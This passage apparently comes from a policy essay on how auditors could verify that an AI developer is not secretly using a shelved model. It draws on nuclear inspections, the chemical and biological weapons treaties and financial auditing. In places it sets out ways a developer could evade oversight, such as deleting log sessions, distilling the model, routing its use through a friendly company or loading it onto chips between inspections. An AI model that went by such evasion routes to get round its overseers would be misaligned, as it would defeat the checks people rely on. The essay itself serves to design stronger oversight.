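3. They compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each bomb.
4. They interviewed the main staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed.

The records had gaps. Nobody had tracked the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because staff considered it ordinary metal. De Klerk had also ordered officials on 17 March 1993 to destroy documents about the weapons, and they finished on 23 March, a day before the announcement. According to South African History Online, this complicated the accounting, and the agency confirmed the dismantlement only in August 1994.

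Kelley's first lesson is not to destroy evidence before someone has analysed it thoroughly. But the inspectors recommended destroying the remaining design records after three months, since these could have helped someone else build a bomb. A developer shelving a dangerous model has a similar conflict. It should agree with the auditor on which records to keep before it deletes anything, because most prompts and answers disappear within about 30 days.

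South Africa's cooperation and the physics of uranium made this work possible. The plant could produce only a limited amount from the uranium fed into it, so the records set an upper limit on how much could be missing. Training records could not set a similar limit on the number of copies of X.

The inspectors also had to define "destroyed". They counted a part as destroyed if rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. By that standard, deleting 99 of 100 copies of a model achieves nothing, because the developer can restore the deleted copies from the last one at almost no cost.

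Even with South Africa's cooperation, the IAEA did not conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the original declaration (Belfer Center, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*).

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, seems to give its members a strong way to check undeclared sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in that country, declared or not. The suspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and cannot refuse the inspection, though it can cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection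 it considers abusive by a three-quarters vote.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW, which implements the convention, carried out more than 5,500 other inspections between 1997 and 2014. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but did not request one. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead.

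A state probably has good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. Each year without a request also makes the first request look more hostile.

AI companies and governments could make surprise inspections routine, so that nobody would have to accuse a developer of anything to inspect it. The IAEA already conducts some inspections at random times and short notice. An auditor could similarly use a lottery to choose which of a developer's buildings to inspect.

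When a verifier finds something odd during an inspection, it also needs options short of an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the executive council to clear up a doubt, and can request a special session of all members if the doubt remains after 60 days. Baker and colleagues suggest a longer series of steps for AI. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or team more intensively, then see data that would normally stay secret. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips during the investigation. This would stop a violation on those chips, but it would do a lot of harm if the developer was innocent.

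Syria's original declaration also seems to have been incomplete. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and its declared weapons were then destroyed. But Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has resumed inspections and confirmed the destruction of at least 42 more aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Two months later the OPCW said it was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the work in Syria might have to pause. Anyone setting up an inspectorate for AI should collect several years' funding in advance, so that no member can weaken it by paying late.

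### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

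The Soviet programme is a warning against relying on insiders alone. Tens of thousands of people knew something about it, yet hardly any told the outside world for about 15 years. A Soviet scientist who spoke up risked prison or worse, while an employee in California risks her job and her shares. Silence from insiders is therefore better evidence of compliance at an American company than in a police state, and a verifier checking a state's own AI laboratory should give such silence much less weight.

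Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies and defence laboratories.

Germs also resemble model weights more closely than plutonium does. Someone with a small vial can grow as much as they want, so an inspector learns little from weighing the stock. But growing germs on a large scale takes specialised equipment, just as running a large model takes chips, and inspectors have a better chance of finding the equipment.

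### Comparing plutonium, chips and weights

How much of the nuclear system carries over to AI depends on whether inspectors are looking for chips or weights.

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs reactors or enrichment plants | Needs one of a few advanced factories | Copying a file |
| Counting | By weight, with some error | One by one | Unreliable, since copying leaves the original unchanged |
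| Physical traces | Radiation and lasting particles | Electricity use and heat while running | None that identify a stored copy |
| Smallest amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 16 chips, to run one copy of X | One copy |
| Time needed to misuse it | About a week to a year, depending on its form | Possibly minutes | Possibly minutes, with chips available |

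Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical objects, which Harack and colleagues point out makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Baker and colleagues add that the chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space in large numbers, so inspectors can monitor them without looking into much unrelated activity. Inspectors would learn much less from water use, since many other industries use water and some data centres need little.

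Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the supply of chips is much easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and it needs machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. This argument is good for new chips leaving the factory in large numbers, but weaker for the 16 chips needed to run X, because companies and universities around the world already own millions of chips.

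Brundage similarly thinks it may be very feasible to monitor the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to monitor the top 100, let alone the top 1,000. It may also be hard to tell whether a company has switched off an important safety feature that was slowing down its research.

The last row of the table may show the most serious difference. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, or 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. It uses these estimates to decide how often it must inspect to have a chance of finding a theft in time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb. For AI, Brundage thinks that some important changes could take hours, minutes or even seconds. A developer could load X onto approved chips after an inspector left for lunch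 and remove it before she came back. She would therefore learn little about use from monthly visits, and would need equipment that kept monitoring the chips between them.

### Which inspection tools would work for AI?

Many writers have proposed or rejected an "IAEA for AI". Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets that argument aside and asks which of the agency's 24 verification tools have an equivalent in AI. She discusses three in detail:

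| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers and other public information | A similar public database on models and chips | High |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers, for example on computing use or outside audits | Medium |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at each plant | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

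Independent researchers could build a database of public information about AI developers without permission from any company or government. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. An AI version might reveal a contradiction, such as a job advertisement or conference talk that mentions a model the company says it has shelved, but it would not detect a private copy that nobody had mentioned in public.

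Voluntary reports depend on developers' goodwill, and a developer could leave out the one fact that matters. The hardware list would be far more useful, because compute accounting starts from such a list. Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately. These views are compatible, because counting chips is technically easy and the obstacle is legal authority. A single developer could agree to a count in a contract, or a national government could require one, without waiting for an international body.

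Her most useful recommendation is to combine sources, as the IAEA does. The agency compares what a state declares with what its inspectors measure and what it learns elsewhere. An auditor checking model X could similarly compare the developer's hardware list with public records of its chip purchases and the auditor's own readings from its electricity meters. The developer would then have to falsify or evade all three to hide a thousand chips.

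Krawec notes that critics, including the political scientist Michael Horowitz, have often dismissed the nuclear comparison because of differences in the technology, enforcement and the role of states. She replies that they usually object to copying the whole organisation, while she is comparing individual tools. That is a fair answer for chip lists and public databases, but not for material accounting of model weights, because that method depends on a substance that nobody can copy.

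Harack and colleagues also think that deals to share chips or knowledge are roughly as verifiable as earlier deals on civilian nuclear energy, and carry the same risk that the recipient will misuse what it gets. Rules about what a computer may calculate, by contrast, have no close precedent.

### What inspectors may learn

Inspectors can learn secrets in all of these systems. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements for lessons about AI, including how to manage the tradeoff between transparency and security.

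When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it had drawings and instructions for a bomb. Ordinary inspectors should not have seen these, because they could have learned from them how to build one. According to Kelley, the IAEA's members agreed to send two inspectors with security clearances from countries that already had nuclear weapons. The two inspectors read the documents and then searched for equipment that could have made the parts.

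Such people would be harder to find for an AI audit. The experts most likely to understand a leading developer's systems work for its competitors, and they could learn something valuable from the visit. Former employees already know many of the developer's secrets, but they may have friends there or own shares in the company.

### Companies and states

A company is easier to inspect than a state in one important way, because it is subject to courts. A judge can order it to hand over records, fine it for refusing and send an executive to prison for lying under oath. The IAEA has no such power over a government. Kelley says that demanding a special inspection could cause a major crisis, because it involves the rights of a sovereign state. North Korea responded to such a demand in 1993 by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American AI developer can't escape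 American law so easily, although it could move some of its work abroad.

A national regulator could therefore use powers that international inspectors have mostly left unused. If lawmakers had given it the authority, it could search a data centre after a week of suspicion without causing a diplomatic crisis.

This advantage disappears when the claim has to convince another country. If an American court found that a developer had kept its promise to withhold a model, Chinese officials might not believe the court, and they could not send their own police to check. The two governments would need an agreement that provided for inspectors they both accepted. Even then, they might agree on the facts and still fight. Brundage wrote about the IAEA during the bombing of Iran, and observed that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about the country's nuclear programme.

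## What does financial auditing teach?

Thousands of listed companies have to open their books to financial auditors every year, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly deal with governments. Like the inspectors, auditors have to look for things missing from the records.

### What a set of accounts claims

Each line in a company's accounts implies several claims, which auditors call *assertions*. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, and its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, sorts assertions into five types. Each type has a rough equivalent for a restricted model.

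| Assertion | In the accounts | For model X |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The cash is really in the bank | The declared work really took place |
| Completeness | No debt is missing | No use of X is missing |
| Valuation or allocation | Each amount is right | Token counts and chip-hours are right |
| Rights and obligations | The company owns the assets and owes the debts | Each account belongs to an approved organisation |
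| Presentation and disclosure | Descriptions and categories are right | A "safety test" really was one |

Auditors test for existence and completeness in opposite directions. To check existence, an auditor picks entries from the company's ledger and looks for the invoice, contract or warehouse stock behind each. To check completeness, she must start from evidence outside the ledger and see whether the ledger includes each item.

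Companies usually want to exaggerate what they own and play down what they owe, so auditors concentrate on checking that the listed assets exist and that the list of debts is complete. A developer hiding its use of X would have reason to falsify its records in both ways, leaving sessions out of the access log and exaggerating its declared work so that its chips seemed fully used.

### Debts that nobody wrote down

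The usual completeness test for debts is the *search for unrecorded liabilities*. If a company's books close on 31 December and the auditor arrives in February, she might do the following:

1. She lists the large payments the company has made since the new year, along with any unpaid bills.
2. She finds out when each supplier delivered the goods or did the work.
3. If this was before 31 December, she checks that the year-end debts include the bill.
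4. She writes to regular suppliers, including some that the company says it owes nothing, and asks what they are owed.

If the company paid $400,000 on 20 January for parts that arrived on 15 December, its year-end debts should include that $400,000.

An auditor could search for undeclared uses of X in the same way. She could start outside the access log, with jobs that ran on the developer's clusters, AI-written code, and cloud invoices that arrived after the quarter ended. For each, she would ask which model did the work. This would have a good chance of finding a team that used X openly without knowing that it needed permission.

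This approach would be much less effective at detecting secret use of X. Unrecorded debts tend to surface because suppliers want to be paid, but no supplier bills the developer for an employee's private conversation with X. The developer does get an electricity bill, but the bill doesn't show which model used the electricity.

The financial version of the test can help more directly with rented hardware. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A verifier could compare contracts like these with the data centres a developer had declared. To hide a rented site, the developer would also have to keep it out of its financial accounts and risk committing accounting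 fraud.

But financial auditors look only for *material* errors, meaning those large enough to matter to an investor. One rule of thumb for companies without steady profits sets the threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, which would give a threshold of $166 million to $332 million, enough to buy roughly 5,500 to 11,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. The 16 chips needed to run X would cost $480,000, so an auditor could properly approve the accounts without knowing about them. An audit of X needs its own threshold, measured in copies or sessions.

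### Two strengths of assurance

After a full audit, an auditor gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. She states that in her opinion the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a *review*, which is quicker and cheaper, she mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd. She then gives *limited assurance*, stating only that nothing she saw suggests the accounts need changing.

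"We found no sign of unauthorised access to X" is a weaker statement than a conclusion that no such access occurred, but a hurried reader could easily mistake one for the other. The paper that proposed four assurance levels for AI audits recommends that auditors make this difference explicit.

Reasonable assurance requires better evidence as well as more of it. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence from the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. Collecting more weak evidence of the same type doesn't make up for its weakness. Interviewing staff is never enough by itself, so an evaluator inside an AI developer who relied only on interviews would not meet the standard.

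### Wirecard

The best-known way to get evidence from an outsider is an *external confirmation*. The auditor writes to a company's bank and asks how much money the company has there, and the bank replies directly to her. She has to control the exchange because the company could otherwise forge the reply.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed after its auditor, EY, failed to properly confirm the company's cash. Wirecard's accounts included €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, that trustees supposedly held for it in Asia. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion of this money. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

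By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks told EY that the documents were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency on 25 June. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

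An AI auditor could make the same mistake by accepting a cloud provider's usage report that the developer emailed. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should now find out how a company received such an electronic document, and test whether the company changed it or whether its controls would have prevented changes. Getting the report directly from the cloud provider would be safer still.

### Enron

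Enron, an American energy company, left debts off its balance sheet. Neal Batson, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, calculated that the balance sheet should have shown $22.1 billion of debt at the end of 2000, not $10.2 billion.

One way Enron did this was to borrow through separate entities that it did not count as part of the company. Accounting practice allowed it to exclude an entity if, among other conditions, an independent investor had put up at least 3% of the entity's capital and stood to lose it. One entity, Chewco, appeared to have about $11.4 million of outside money. But a side agreement reserved $6.6 million in cash to protect the lender behind that investment, so too little of it was at risk. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, said nobody had shown it this agreement.

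When Enron conceded in November 2001 that Chewco had failed the test, it had to bring Chewco and a related partnership into its accounts. This added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. Enron went bankrupt the following month.

Enron's problem lay in which entities it counted as part of the company, so Andersen could have confirmed every debt on the balance sheet without discovering it. A developer could similarly have a friendly company run X on its behalf, or distil X into a smaller model and declare that the restriction didn't cover it. An auditor should therefore examine whatever falls just outside the developer's claim, and ask executives to state in writing that there are no side agreements.

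### When a client blocks the auditor

Most audits end in a clean opinion. If an auditor couldn't check something important, she can give a *qualified* opinion, which approves the accounts except for that item. If the gap could affect much of the accounts, she issues a *disclaimer*, which gives no opinion. American auditors ordinarily disclaim when the client has imposed a significant restriction on the audit. The SEC generally won't accept accounts with a disclaimer or an opinion qualified for such a gap, so a listed company that blocks its auditor can lose access to the stock market.

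Investors also pay attention to missing evidence. Wirecard hired another firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not establish whether a large part of the company's revenue existed, because it lacked the records. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found nothing incriminating, but Wirecard's shares fell by about a quarter that day.

AI evaluators have negotiated the right to say when redactions affect their conclusions, but developers face no penalty when evaluators use it. Anthropic withdrew a check of its computing records partway through METR's assessment, and METR could only report the withdrawal. A law could impose a consequence, for example by forbidding a developer to describe X as restricted in its official filings until an auditor has been able to give an opinion on it.

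### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports. If they knowingly certify a false report, they face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do it wilfully.

But convictions are hard to win. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to face charges under this rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who argued that his subordinates had deceived him. An executive who certified a false claim about X could argue the same.

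The act also requires managers to assess their company's *internal controls*, the procedures meant to prevent mistakes and fraud, and auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion on them. This may be the most useful reform to copy for AI. A log of X's use could be complete on the day of an audit only by luck. An auditor who has established that no server can load X without creating a record has some reason to trust the log for the rest of the year. Managers can still override controls, so she would also need to test for overrides.

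Newly listed companies don't need this opinion until their second annual report, so Anthropic probably won't have to publish one before early 2028. The opinion will cover controls over financial reporting, not controls over who uses Mythos.

### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the PCAOB, which examines a selection of each large firm's audits every year. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of these audits in which inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

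| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mainly choose audits that look risky, so deficiency rates across all audits are probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The Center represents audit firms, but the point is fair. Still, an auditor who skipped an important test may have missed an error that nobody has found since.

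EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a sceptical lawyer suspects that the inspectors have become more lenient. The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year, when earlier trends pointed to 14% to 17%. The lawyer puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at one in 14,000.

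During the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The board's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the penalties the board imposed on auditors halved in 2025, to about $17.6 million.

This doesn't prove that anyone softened the reports, but firms can challenge draft findings in private and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether audits or inspections have changed. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards approved by the government. Such a body would be more trustworthy if it had to publish how many draft findings it dropped and if politicians could not easily cut its budget.

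### Were the reforms worth the cost?

The rules on internal controls were expensive. In a survey by Financial Executives International, a professional association, 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion reported spending an average of $4.36 million on compliance in the first year. Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies just above and below the size at which the rules began to apply. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the costs reduced their market value.

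Exempting small companies from the auditor's opinion on controls also had a downside. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that exempt companies lost $719 million in future earnings because they left weaknesses in their controls unfixed.

There is reasonable evidence that inspecting auditors helps. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies on the wider effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that compliance costs had fallen over time and financial reporting had probably improved, but they could not tell from the research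 how much of the improvement was due to the act or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

### Who pays the auditor?

Companies pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also put independent board members in charge of hiring the auditor and made an audit's lead partners step aside after five years.

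The strongest evidence that payment affects auditors' reports comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

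Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make AI auditors less dependent on developers. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. A common fund to pay auditors would be easy enough to set up, since a levy on listed companies and brokers already funds the PCAOB. Canadian Accountant puts that levy at $306 million. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because so few organisations can audit a leading AI developer.

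Developers could also copy the rule about independent board members without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the company's directors and whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Those directors could choose the company's AI auditor and set the fee.

### What developers tell investors

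Securities law already punishes some false claims about AI models. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filings discussed safety at some length. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Rijo found that the 2 November version added a statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress.

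No official vouches for such statements. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Accountants audit the annual figures in a prospectus, but not its description of who can use a model.

The law relies on lawsuits instead. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue over a material falsehood in the registration documents without proving that the company intended to deceive. Suppose the developer of X wrote in its prospectus that only 40 organisations could use X, when thieves had already taken the weights. If the theft made the company worth less, investors could probably recover some of their losses even if the managers had not known about it. If an outsider had merely used X for a single session, the false statement would probably not be material.

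Other public statements, such as press releases, fall under an SEC regulation called Rule 10b-5, which also covers sales of shares in private companies. Investors suing under it have to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the rule's main provision on statements, although a misleading half-truth does. A developer could therefore often say nothing about its internal use of X. It would take a much bigger risk by announcing that it had "shelved" X while its engineers used the model every day.

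Such suits are becoming more common. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) counts seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) sorts the suits into those about exaggerated claims about AI, failures to disclose its risks or limits, and failures of the algorithms.

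The government's best-known cases involve companies that claimed to have AI they lacked. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines completed most of the purchases by hand.

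An investigator can test such a claim by asking to see the AI, which doesn't work when a developer denies using X.

State AI laws may increase the legal risk of making inconsistent statements. The law firm Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that a company whose disclosures under these laws differ from what it tells investors could be liable under both the state laws and the rules on investor disclosures. If a developer told California in a confidential summary that its staff relied on a model, and told investors that it had shelved that model, a lawyer with both documents would have a strong case, though someone would first have to obtain the confidential summary.

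### What the books have that the logs lack

Accountants measure nearly everything in money and follow detailed rules on what belongs in each category. AI developers can count tokens, chip-hours or sessions, but they have no common rule on whether an automatic test counts as a "use" of model X, or whether a fine-tuned copy of X is still X.

Companies also use *double-entry bookkeeping*, which records every transaction in at least two places. When a company buys a chip for $30,000, its equipment goes up by $30,000 and its cash goes down by the same amount. If a bookkeeper enters only one half, the totals won't match. If she leaves out both halves, the books still balance, but they show $30,000 more cash than the bank does, which a confirmation from the bank will reveal.

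Deleting a session from an ordinary access log creates no imbalance that an auditor could detect. Compute accounting works a little like double-entry bookkeeping, because a missing session leaves some chip time unexplained, but this method can expose only large omissions.

The bank in this example is an independent counterparty, and most financial transactions have one. Customers and cloud companies can be the counterparty for outside use of X, but when an employee uses X on the developer's own chips, no other organisation has a record of it.

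American auditors also have to keep their working papers for seven years, while AI developers delete most prompts and answers after about 30 days. A developer could at least keep its records of who used X for seven years.
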